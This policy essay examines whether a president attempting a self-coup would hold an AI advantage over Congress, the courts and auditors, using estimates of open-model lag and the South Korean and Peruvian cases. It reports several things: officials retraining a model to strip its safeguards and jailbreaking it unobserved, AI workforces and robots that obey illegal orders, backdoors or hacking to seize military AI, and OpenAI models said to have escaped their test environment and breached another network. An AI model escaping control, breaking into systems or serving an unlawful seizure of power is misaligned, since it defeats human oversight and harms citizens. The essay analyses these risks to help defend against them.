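Once the state has such a copy, it can run the model on a large scale on its own chips without asking for more capacity. If each copy needs 16 processors, a machine the size of El Capitan could run about 2,750 copies at once, each working on its own tasks day and night. A president could have them read every message officials had sent on government systems and flag the officials who seemed likely to refuse an unlawful order. That job would once have required hundreds of trusted people, any of whom might have warned somebody.

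The developer would also not see how officials used the model, because the state keeps the logs on a government machine. Safeguards that the developer trained into the model would still work to some extent, but officials who had the parameters could retrain the model to remove those safeguards. They could also try as many jailbreaks as they liked without anyone noticing.

Contractors, mostly universities and companies, manage 16 of the 17 national laboratories, and their staff would have to free up computing capacity, install the model and keep it running. Some might refuse, or tell Congress, as soldiers and officials have done in past self-coups. A president would find it easier to rely on a small group of loyal technicians at a site few others could enter.

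A government's copy of a model also becomes outdated if the developer stops sending new versions. A government that holds a leading model in January will still be using the same one in December, while courts and newspapers buy newer ones. The developer can do nothing about the copies already running, but it can let the defenders catch up by refusing updates.

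## Fourth step: measure the gap between the executive and its checks

An aide in the US Senate can ask ChatGPT to summarise a bill but cannot let an AI program work through the office's files. The Senate's sergeant at arms, who runs the chamber's security and computing, set that restriction without the president's involvement. When a legislature or court has worse AI than the executive, an analyst should find out whether the executive denied it something better, it refused the better tool itself, or nobody paid for one. A legislature can lift its own restrictions by instructing its staff, but it may have to go to court to lift restrictions the executive imposed.

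Congress had fallen behind the executive before chatbots were widely used. In 2019 Marci Harris, a co-founder of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, described what she called an interbranch pacing problem. According to the Brennan Center, she meant that Congress becomes less able to act as an equal as it falls behind the executive.

### Congress

In March 2026 the Senate sergeant at arms' office approved three chatbots for work with Senate data, according to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. Every employee can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat and gets a free licence for either Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT. The rules were tighter in 2023, when the Senate allowed early chatbots only for research and non-sensitive data, as FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports.

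Under the sergeant at arms' rules, the chatbots can read only what an aide pastes into them and cannot search Senate drives, shared folders or email by themselves, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. As of that September 2026 report, the office had not authorised any *agents*, programs such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It was vetting some for specific uses but had set no date.

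The caution is reasonable because an agent that can read a senator's files might also leak them. Daniel Schuman, who runs a think tank on government institutions, told NPR that this risk is significant but does not fully explain the delay. He argued that the sergeant at arms would take the blame for a leak, so the office has an incentive to slow most things down. He thought the office would probably move faster if Senate leaders asked. Meanwhile, some offices are improvising, such as that of Senator Bernie Moreno, who said it had an AI staffer called Albert. His office did not tell NPR what Albert ran on or whether it complied with the rules.

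The House has been quicker, after a slow start. Its chief administrative officer banned Copilot in 2024, FedScoop reports, but by September 2025 the House was preparing to roll it out, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). The House bought 6,000 licences, and staff were using about half of them by August 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). People familiar with the House's operations told the newspaper that it moved quickly partly to keep up with the executive branch, since Congress cannot oversee agencies whose methods it doesn't understand.

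House staff are also allowed to use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The Senate has not approved Claude, and a trainer from POPVOX points out in AEI's *Can Congress Use AI* that aides from the two chambers may therefore not have the same tools when they work together. In 2025 the House was also evaluating USAi, the GSA's platform for executive agencies. If House staff came to rely on it, the GSA could switch off their models.

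The House is held back mostly by its own procedures. Aubrey Wilson told House appropriators in March 2026 that security reviews of new tools often take more than a year and that some applicants never get a formal answer (Wilson 2026, *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Every submission goes through the same process, whatever its risk. The House's AI Center of Excellence had no dedicated staff or money. Wilson was not a neutral witness, because she works for POPVOX, which trains congressional staff and was asking for a new office to do more of that work. But she used to oversee modernisation for the committee that supervises House operations, and her requests were modest: $500,000 to speed up reviews, $650,000 for eight support bodies to try out AI tools, and $1 million for the new office.

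Senate aides with security clearances would have to check any classified claim about a model's abilities, but it is unclear which AI tools those with the most sensitive jobs can use. When reporters asked whether Intelligence Committee aides could use chatbots in their work, the Republicans' spokesperson did not immediately respond and the Democrats' declined to comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

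### Courts, auditors and inspectors general

The federal courts have no common set of AI tools. In Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas says the 94 federal districts have "basically 94 independent IT departments". A task force of judges and court staff issued interim guidance in July 2025, according to a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). Under the guidance, judges should not delegate decisions to AI and should verify its output, but each court decides which tools to approve.

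Judges have reasons to be careful about using AI. In 2025 the chambers of two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, used it to draft rulings that contained errors. Katherine Forrest, a retired federal judge, told Law360 that many courts also lack the money for vetted tools or for staff to run them.

Individual judges are using AI anyway. In a random-sample survey by Northwestern University, 60% of the judges said they used at least one AI tool in their work, according to Merken's *Un tribunal de Louisiane achète des serveurs d'IA*. About 25 judges from Pennsylvania and nearby states are trying ChatGPT and similar tools through a university project, according to World Journal's *費城聯邦法官試用AI輔助審案 引發疑慮*. Ho and Martin (2026) argue in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that judges face an "unsatisfactory menu" of AI options. The patchwork has one advantage in a self-coup, because nobody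 could cut off 94 separately run districts by cancelling a single contract.

State courts matter too, since disputes over American elections often start there, and they vary even more:

- New Jersey has built its own secure tool on a public model, with more than 2,000 users.
- New York approved the free version of ChatGPT but prohibits paid subscriptions, according to Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff*.
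- Cook County, which includes Chicago, had not cleared its judges to use AI at all when Law360 spoke to one of them.
- A Louisiana appeals court bought two AI servers for about $65,000 each, so that it could run its own applications while it tests commercial ones.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, is probably better equipped than most checks on the executive. Wilson left it out of her proposed fund for support bodies because it already has an Innovation Lab. Congress funds the GAO, so the White House cannot simply cancel its software. But Congress can weaken it too, and in 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its budget by about half.

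Inspectors general are more exposed because they work inside the agencies they investigate. The law requires each agency to provide its inspector general with offices, equipment and communications. Some of the larger offices run their own systems, but an inspector who uses the agency's network will lose access to any AI supplier the agency blocks. Inspectors can also lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed about seventeen in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

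### Three other countries

In England and Wales the executive helps to manage the judges' AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, guides senior judges who work on AI adoption with the Ministry of Justice and its agency, the courts service. Judges already have Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official devices. The statement makes judicial independence a condition of any use of AI, and nothing suggests that ministers have interfered. An analyst would still want to know whether a minister could end the Copilot contract.

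In December 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court launched its own generative AI tool, MARIA, which helps staff draft case reports and summaries. Nine months later, the court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro of plotting a coup to stay in office after he lost the 2022 election, so it has direct experience of the kind of case a defender's AI might have to help with.

Italy's Chamber of Deputies also commissioned its own tools. In July 2025 it presented one for legislative research, one for drafting amendments, and a chatbot that answers citizens' questions about deputies' work.

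A parliament or court that controls its own AI tool is harder to cut off, but the tool may become outdated. Wilson urged Congress not to buy custom models through multi-year contracts, because the commercial market moves so quickly that the models would be out of date on delivery.

| Defender | AI it can use | What holds it back | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | Copilot, and either Gemini or ChatGPT | No agents and no access to files | The Senate |
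| US House | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Slow reviews and an unfunded AI centre | The House |
| US federal courts | Depends on the district | No common standard and little money | The courts, and Congress for the money |
| GAO | Tools from its own lab | Its budget | Congress |
| US inspectors general | Often whatever the agency allows | Dependence on the agency's network | The executive |
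| Judges in England and Wales | Copilot Chat | Shared management of AI adoption | The judges and the Ministry of Justice |
| Brazil's Supreme Court | Its own drafting tool | The tool may fall behind | The court |
| Italy's Chamber of Deputies | Its own tools for research and amendments | The tools may fall behind | The Chamber |

The White House thus caused very little of the everyday gap between the American branches. Senate staff would have no AI agents even if it did nothing. Its own contribution was limited to the June export order, the unpublished list of trusted partners and the cancelled discount on Claude, but those cases show that it could widen the gap quickly.

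### The executive

Ordinary government departments are less advanced in their use of AI than a legislator might fear. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the AI inventories that 20 agencies published for 2025. NASA listed two chatbots, one in pilot and one only planned, both using Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model. The Office of Personnel Management was still testing Claude in a closed environment when the president banned Anthropic.

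Some departments did benefit from having several suppliers to choose from. About 100 engineers at the Treasury had been writing software with Claude. After the ban they moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and began to test xAI's Grok, and a spokesman said the switch had gone easily. The State Department's internal chatbot, which thousands of staff use, already ran on several models, so the department could drop Claude and keep the chatbot running.

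The inventories leave out national security uses and the whole Defense Department, where the executive has the most AI. In mid-2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it opened its GenAI.mil platform, at first with Gemini, to about three million military and civilian staff. It also has agreements with eight companies for classified systems, and its National Security Agency reportedly uses Mythos. By comparison, Senate rules amended in May 2026 let the sergeant at arms approve initial contract awards of up to $500,000, according to the Congressional Record's *Amendments to Senate Procurement Regulations*.

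Secrecy can slow the executive down as well. Microsoft gave American intelligence agencies a version of GPT-4 on an isolated network in May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released the model to the public. The Defense Department's 18 months of vetting for Claude would have caused a similar delay if the department had not kept updating the model. An analyst should therefore look for the best AI that a small group around the incumbent can use, rather than assume that all his officials have it.

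### Why the gap has four parts

A model's age is the easiest part of the gap to measure, and most published comparisons measure only that. Suppose the White House and a congressional committee subscribe to the same model on the same day. The committee has no lag in model age, but it could still be behind on safeguards, compute, data, and tools.

Safeguards can make one copy of a model less useful than another. Microsoft designed the House's Copilot to refuse political requests, and it told one staffer that it could not "create content that criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups". That makes sense for a taxpayer-funded tool, but on the night of a self-coup, a legislator who asked it for a statement condemning the president would probably get the same refusal. This would do little harm, because she could write the statement herself or ask another chatbot.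 Cybersecurity is a more serious case. With a safeguard like the one on Fable 5, which passed cybersecurity questions to an older model, a legislature using the public version would get the older model's answers when it asked for help during an attack.

Compute determines how many copies of an AI model can work at once. A Senate licence gives one aide one assistant, while a government with a machine like El Capitan could run thousands of copies. Congress could rent more compute from a cloud company, if the company agreed. The Louisiana court's two servers are a sensible experiment, but hardware at that price probably has too little memory on its chips for the strongest open-weight models, which need hundreds of gigabytes.

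The last part of the gap is what each side's models can read and do. An executive can connect an agent to tax records, personnel files, satellite images and intelligence reports, but the Senate's chatbots cannot open a shared folder. House rules keep constituents' information out of chatbots, for good privacy reasons. The Library of Congress asked for $5.4 million for a platform on which the Congressional Research Service, which analyses policy for legislators, could train models on confidential congressional data. Wilson opposed the Library's plan for spending the money because it would accept no errors, a standard no current model can meet. The Service had tested AI on bill summaries for years and still had thousands of bills waiting to be summarised.

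Published scores are a poor guide to this part. The AI newsletter Interconnects criticises the usual comparisons for testing every model on coding tasks with the same simple setup, instead of with products such as Claude Code that resemble what the models train with. A defender who can use only a chat window may therefore get much less out of a model than they would expect from its score.

### How far behind an open-weight model would leave them

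If defenders lose their commercial accounts, they can switch to an open-weight model they have already downloaded. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average.

Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. Epoch counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of those recalculations.

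That test is generous. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That beat GPT-5, which had scored 150 in August 2025, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. On these scores, Kimi was at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew daily until a better open-weight model came out.

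Epoch also measured the gap in index points and got an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a lag of four months would produce a gap of only 5 points, below the measured range. The six-month lag from the stricter test would produce a gap of 7.5 points, which fits much better. Six months is probably the better single estimate, with four as the optimistic end.

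Even six months may be too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, though it warns that some private testers may have run the open models through services that degraded them. Epoch's index also leaves out models that companies have built but not released, which an executive might see early.

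For attacks on computer networks and defence against them, the estimates are somewhat longer:

- In July 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 4 to 7 months behind. Its earlier internal tests had put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind.
- In October, Epoch put the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on its cyber index, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
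- CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" at cyber tasks, although it was probably the best open-weight model at them when it came out.

A model that far behind can still be useful. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its network in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

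These figures hold only if the defenders have enough hardware. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A court that could run only such a model might be up to a year behind, even though far better models were free to download.

### A scenario with numbers

This example is hypothetical but uses current estimates. A president gets a new model one month before its release, about what the 30-day window for government access allows. The legislature and courts have lost their commercial accounts and use an open-weight model four months behind the best one on sale, which puts them five months behind the president.

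At 15 points a year, a five-month gap equals 15 × 5/12, or about 6 points on Epoch's index. The gap can also be measured by the length of task each model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every four months, as recent estimates suggest, the president's model can handle tasks 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, times as long as the defenders' model can. If the defenders' model could manage ten hours of a person's work, his could manage about 24.

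The answer depends heavily on who keeps access to what:

| Variation | Gap in months | Points on the index | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario as described | 5 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Defenders keep their commercial accounts | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| The open-weight lag is six months (stricter test) | 7 | 9 | 3.4 |
| The open-weight lag is eight months (public tests hide half of it) | 9 | 11 | 4.8 |
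| Defenders can run only a small model that is a year behind | 13 | 16 | 9.5 |
| The executive bans its best supplier, and defenders keep their accounts | Defenders lead by 1 | Defenders lead by 1 | Defenders' tasks 1.2 times as long |
| The executive bans its best supplier, and defenders lose their accounts | 3 | 4 | 1.7 |

Filling in the last two rows requires an estimate of how far the best supplier leads the next one. In Epoch's table for May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6. That difference equals about two months of progress, though the margins of error overlap so much that Google's model could be the better one. A president who banned OpenAI would fall about two months behind anyone who still used it, and early access to Google's next model would recover one of those months. When President Trump banned Anthropic, Congress and the courts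 could still buy Claude, so an executive can put itself behind its own checks by banning a supplier.

Keeping the commercial accounts open helps the defenders more than anything else in the table. It cuts the gap from five months to one, even if the president still gets every model early. Adequate hardware comes next, because without it a four-month fallback can become a twelve-month one.

The one-month head start probably overstates the president's advantage. The government gets pre-release access for testing, under agreed limits on use and with detailed logs. A president attempting a self-coup might ignore those limits, but he would need a few testers to help him, and the developer might notice. Most of his administration would still be using ordinary products, some as old as NASA's.

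The calculation also accounts only for the model's age. Senate staff who kept their accounts would be one month behind in the table, but they would still have no agents, and METR's figures describe what models can do as agents. An aide with a chat window has to break up a long task and supervise each step, so the ratio of 1.2 understates how far behind the Senate would be.

No index can convert these numbers into the odds that either side wins. Epoch builds its score from tests in subjects such as mathematics and programming, so a six-point difference cannot be used to estimate how much more likely a president is to persuade a general, or a legislature to reach its quorum before the troops arrive.

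### What the defenders cannot see

Two senior House Democrats tried to find out in late October 2026 how the president himself uses AI. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the ranking members of the Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to him after press reports that he had "spent hours" with Grok during an Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025. He had reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November on:

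- the rules for keeping records of what the president and his staff ask chatbots and what they get back;
- the contracts with suppliers;
- the systems that detect breaches of the rules;
- cybersecurity and control over who can see the data;
- any past incidents that had raised concerns.

Raskin and Garcia were worried mainly about bad advice. They called Grok a "Hitler-friendly chatbot" and cited a strike on an Iranian school that killed 123 children, which they suggested might have followed a chatbot's faulty advice. But the contracts would also help show whether the White House has models that Congress does not, which is what matters for a self-coup. If the press reports are accurate and the president was using the ordinary version of Grok, he had no AI advantage over any member of Congress with a subscription.

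The senior Democrats on these two committees had to start from newspaper stories. They could not compel an answer, because members of the minority cannot issue subpoenas on their own. That changes in January 2027, when their party takes control of the House, though the president's November order would require an AI contractor to report any subpoena to the White House.

The executive would find it easier to examine Congress's AI, since much of it runs on the systems of companies that also work for the government. The public can see little of either branch's AI. Congress publishes no list of the tools it has approved, which makes it hard to compare the chambers with the agencies they oversee, as Wilson told FedScoop.

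The most useful evidence, the record of what officials asked AI systems, may not survive. Raskin and Garcia argue that the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property, covers his prompts and the answers. The National Archives requires agency staff to keep AI output they rely on in a decision, but lets each agency judge when a quick question becomes a federal record. If White House staff treat their chats as personal notes and delete them, investigators who later subpoena the records will find the contracts and invoices but not the prompts.

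## Fifth step: judge whether the gap would change the outcome

Suppose again that the president's AI is five months ahead of the legislature's. The lead helps him only if better AI can do something that his self-coup needs. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon's troops needed a colonel's permission to fly helicopters across Seoul, and the colonel refused. Better advice to Yoon would probably not have changed the colonel's mind. But if software had handled the clearances, even software that was years out of date, nobody would have been there to refuse.

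### What AI could add at each stage

An incumbent preparing a self-coup mostly needs the right people in the right posts. AI can help him find legal powers that nobody has used in years, and it lets him plan with fewer human advisers, any of whom might talk. Defenders can use AI to follow appointments and spending, but they often know enough already. South Korea's opposition guessed months ahead that Yoon was preparing martial law, but it lacked the power to block his military appointments, and a better AI model would not have given it that power.

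To announce a self-coup, a leader needs a speech and a decree, which a competent lawyer or any recent model can draft. Legislators don't need a frontier model to find the clause that bars a president from dissolving them. Both sides are trying to convince soldiers and officials that they will win, and a lead in hacking could matter here. Forethought suggests that a leader with exclusive access to powerful cyber capabilities could break into military communications and make his success look inevitable. Defenders who were months behind in cybersecurity might not find the intrusion in time.

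On the first day of a self-coup, legislators have to assemble a quorum in person, and soldiers have to enter a building or stay out of it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* credits South Korea's recovery to responsive institutions, mobilisation through social media and civic courage. Phones and livestreams helped a good deal, but none of this required a frontier AI model.

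An incumbent who survives the first days of a self-coup still has to run the country, so he needs officials, judges and election staff who will work for him. Davidson told AXRP about a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because dissatisfaction with its rule was so widespread. In Guatemala in 1993, the electoral board blocked Serrano's plan by declining to run his election. AI that could do the jobs of people who refuse to cooperate would make a ruler less dependent on them, and a president with an automated election office might not have needed the board's consent.

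Defenders could also use AI at this stage, mainly to get through documents faster. South Korea's Constitutional Court took 111 days to remove Yoon, during which it examined 16 witnesses and wrote a 114-page decision (Hong 2025, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). AI might have shortened the reading and drafting, but it could not have supplied the six votes needed for removal. The court had only eight justices, and two of them were due to retire two weeks after the ruling.

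### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Forethought's most serious argument is that AI could replace the people a leader depends on. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and some of those people may refuse an unlawful order or warn others about it. Advanced AI could do their work and obey one person, so a leader would no longer have to persuade, pay or frighten thousands of people into helping him.

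A head of state might not need to hide what he was doing. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis with a rival country. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to command them. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, without settling which comes first when they conflict, so the robots obey illegal orders in some circumstances. Davidson thinks this arrangement would go against the intention of the US Constitution but is not confident that the text prohibits it.

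The leader also wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Davidson argues that a tenth of the forces could be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designing AI systems to wait when their orders conflict may therefore be unsafe, because if enough of them waited, the systems that obeyed the leader would win.

Better AI for the defenders would do little about this. The legislature's AI could explain why an order was illegal, but legislators couldn't install it on robots that the government controls. Likewise, an AI system that advises a court has no authority to carry out the court's rulings. The incumbent's advantage would come from deciding whose orders the machines follow, so it would exist even if both sides had identical models.

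*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways power could become concentrated. It adds that someone could take over military AI through political subversion, hidden backdoors, insiders' instructions or hacking, and that the danger could come from people already in power.

The slow aggrandizement that Forethought describes needs less automation. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. A tax office that can audit only one company in a hundred could use cheap AI labour to audit every company that advertises in an opposition newspaper. Each audit might be lawful by itself. AI advice might also help a leader exploit loopholes in constitutional law and weaken checks one at a time, with a plausible excuse for each step.

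Lawyers can already find legal grounds for keeping a leader in power without AI. In Peru, Congress reinterpreted the constitution to let Fujimori run for a third term. AI would make this work cheaper and faster, and it could examine far more statutes and court decisions than a small legal team. But the leader would still need legislators to pass the law and judges to uphold it.

Some of these methods don't need especially good AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across political regimes and identifies features that help authoritarian government, such as overreliance on automation, mass collection of data in one place and gaps in oversight. It finds that systems can have these features without being highly accurate or advanced. A government can therefore harass its critics with an old model, so denying it the most advanced models would give those critics little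 protection.

### How much of this exists in 2026

For Forethought's scenarios about loyal workforces to happen, AI would have to become stronger, and governments and armies would have to deploy it. By late 2026 the US government had given its staff a lot of AI tools, but there is little public evidence that AI had replaced them. Platforms such as GenAI.mil mostly help people who can still refuse an order.

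The February 2026 ban on Claude was an accidental test of how much the government depended on it. Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days, which they probably could not have done if it had been doing the work of whole departments by itself. The Defense Department's six-month phase-out suggests it relied on Claude more.

Weapons are further from full automation than office work. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone. He was defending his company's limits, but suppliers seldom play down their own product without reason. Forethought wrote in 2025 that existing military AI only followed instructions and that human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. There is no public evidence that any army has since acquired machines that could clear a crowded parliament and hold a capital city without soldiers, but much military technology is secret,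 so public evidence may understate what exists.

Researchers disagree about where this is heading. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will inevitably conclude that AI should replace human operators, because it is faster and may be cheaper. It points out that human control helped prevent nuclear war, and asks whether automated weapons can allow the same kind of disobedience. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expects AI to be attractive for administrative, intelligence and command jobs in smaller conflicts. It also accepts that AI could strengthen institutions by improving records and reducing corruption, depending on whether it helps human overseers or replaces them.

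AI advice is closer to being useful than AI soldiers are. In August 2025 Davidson said he had been surprised by studies showing that AI was nearly as persuasive as the best humans, though he was recalling the studies from memory. He expected AI to get good at strategic planning later, because developers can check code automatically but can't easily check a plan for a political struggle.

An incumbent would also have to trust the AI systems he used. A president who handed his security forces to systems like the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July might lose control of those forces himself. That risk could deter a cautious leader, but defenders shouldn't rely on it, because a reckless one might not understand it.

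### Why cooperation may matter more than the model

More than four in five self-coups by elected leaders have succeeded without modern AI, so better advice has limited room to raise the success rate. Most of the failures happened because leaders didn't get the cooperation they needed from other people. Chin and Wright write in Asia Times that success depends on coordinating party allies and military elites, and that even overt military support, which Yoon had at first, is not always decisive.

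The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why in *Seizing Power*, a book about military coups that Davidson discussed on AXRP. Soldiers want to avoid killing their fellow citizens and one another, so they try to join whichever side will win. A plotter therefore must convince everyone that everyone else has already accepted him. He may seize a radio station or gather the generals and announce that they all agree. If nobody objects, each general concludes that the others support the coup, even if most of them privately oppose it.

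A rough calculation illustrates a soldier's choice. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the president will win. The soldier suffers a penalty *a*, such as prison, if he obeys and the president loses, and a penalty *b* if he refuses and the president wins. Looking only at these penalties, he should obey when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, which means when *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the penalties are equal, he obeys when he thinks the president has a better than even chance. If prison would be three times as bad as the punishment for refusing, he obeys only if he is more than 75% sure the president will win.

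AI can affect this choice by changing what soldiers believe, for example through convincing messages or false reports. But a vote in parliament, a general's public refusal or a crowd outside the building also affects it, and these events are harder to fake.

The calculation leaves out conscience. Several South Korean officers later said they had resisted because their orders were unlawful, and did not mention who they had thought would win. They had good reason to claim this once Yoon had lost, but some of them had objected while the outcome was still open. The military lawyers who objected seem to have been doing their ordinary job.

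The high success rate also leaves out leaders who never try, and *Coups and Regimes* finds that coup plotters are highly selective about when they act. In the earlier example, the army's likely refusal deterred five of ten presidents, and four of the other five succeeded. Perfect advice might turn the one failure into a success. Machines that made the army's refusal irrelevant might also lead the five deterred presidents to try and succeed, bringing the total to ten. A loyal AI workforce could therefore be very dangerous even though self-coups already succeed so often.

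### Seoul again, with AI advisers

To see how much advice could matter, suppose Yoon had a model five months ahead of everyone else's but still needed people to carry out every order.

Yoon would have had about nine months to use it, since the first plans date from March 2024. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, the court that sentenced him accepted that the plan was not highly sophisticated, so there was room to improve it. But a capable staff officer could also have pointed out its weaknesses. Yoon told his ministers his decision without asking what they thought, so he may not have wanted criticism from an AI either.

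Good advice might even have stopped him. The leaders of his own party initially repudiated his decision to send troops, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In an honest forecast, their likely opposition would have made his odds much lower. So better advice could prevent some foolish attempts while making the remaining ones more dangerous.

The legislators would have gained little from a better model. They knew they could vote to end martial law, and their problem was getting past about 1,900 police officers. Some climbed over the walls, according to ICONnect.

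AI might have been more useful to military lawyers. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, reported that an order to set up a joint operations room with the police was illegal because martial law was unconstitutional. The 1st Corps sent no troops, but other corps did. A reliable AI legal assistant might have encouraged officers elsewhere to raise the same objection. An ordinary model could probably have done this, provided the officers had access to one whose answers the executive had not influenced.

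The vote at 1:02 a.m. would probably still have taken place, but this is not certain because the timing was close. A brigade commander testified that between 12:50 and 1:00 he was ordered to break down the door and drag the legislators out, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. That was two to twelve minutes before the vote. *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that the attempt looked clumsy at first but that democracy barely survived it. Advice that brought the troops there half an hour earlier might have changed the result.

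### Seoul again, with AI carrying out the orders

Now suppose that both sides have the same model, but the officers who hesitated are replaced by AI systems and robots that put the president's orders first. The events in the table come mainly from Won's account.

| What people did that night | What obedient machines would probably have done |
|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to clear the helicopters, because nobody would clearly explain the flight's purpose. He delayed them by 40 minutes. | Cleared them at the first request |
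| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to remove legislators, but told his troops to wait before crossing the bridge to parliament. | Crossed the bridge |
| Seven military lawyers objected to searching the election commission and seizing its servers. | Started the search without a legal objection |
| The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent officers to parliament but did not help to arrest legislators. | Begun the arrests |
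| The deputy head of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, ignored Yoon's request to help with arrests. | Helped to find the people on the list |
| Soldiers inside parliament tried to avoid violence. | Used as much force as the order allowed |

If machines that never stalled had replaced the officers, the legislators would probably have lost. They voted 155 minutes after Yoon declared martial law, and Colonel Kim's refusals account for 40 of those minutes. Removing only that delay might not have stopped the vote, since other officers were also stalling, but the machines would have removed all of the officers' delays. Citizens could still have blocked the doors, but Yoon could have used force against them without anyone else's agreement.

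Kim's job would be much easier to automate than a soldier's. Approving a flight means comparing a request with a set of rules, which ordinary software can do. The software might have refused the helicopters as he did if the rules required a clear statement of purpose, but it would have let them through if the rules gave automatic priority to the martial law commander. An army could lose this kind of check years before it bought a robot soldier, and its leaders might see the change only as a way to save time.

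Many of those who slowed the self-coup had also helped it, and accounts of who refused which orders conflict. Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, said he defied an order to drag legislators out because it was clearly illegal. But the brigade commander testified that Kwak had passed the order on. Yoon denied giving it, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025). Kwak had sent troops to parliament, so he had reason to emphasise his restraint, and Yoon had even more reason to deny the order. The police chief made no arrests but still got 12 years in prison for his part in the blockade.

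The result is harder to predict if only some of the jobs were automated, because a hesitant officer may obey one order, delay the next and refuse the third as he learns more about what is happening. People can also change sides together when they see others doing so. Developers could in principle design a machine to reconsider its orders too, but Forethought thinks people may be reluctant to let military AI overrule a commander.

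The legislators also needed people to act on their vote. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* reports that in 1952 a South Korean president ignored the National Assembly's resolution to lift martial law. In 2024 the troops did leave. The Asia Business Daily's *Gwak Jong-geun Challenges Yoon Following Hong Jang-won* reports that Yoon says he ordered their withdrawal as soon as the resolution passed, but Kwak testified that he never received such an order and withdrew the special forces on his own judgment. If Kwak is right, the vote worked partly because a commander could decide to leave. Machines under Yoon's sole control would have stayed until he ordered them out.

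### Peru's judges and broadcasters

Fujimori's intelligence chief, Montesinos, had years to weaken the courts and the media, so AI could have affected many more of his decisions. If AI that could only give advice had existed in Peru in the late 1990s, he might have used it to compare judges' rulings, look for loopholes in broadcasting law and write the legal arguments for a third presidential term. He did well enough without it because the government could already dismiss most judges.

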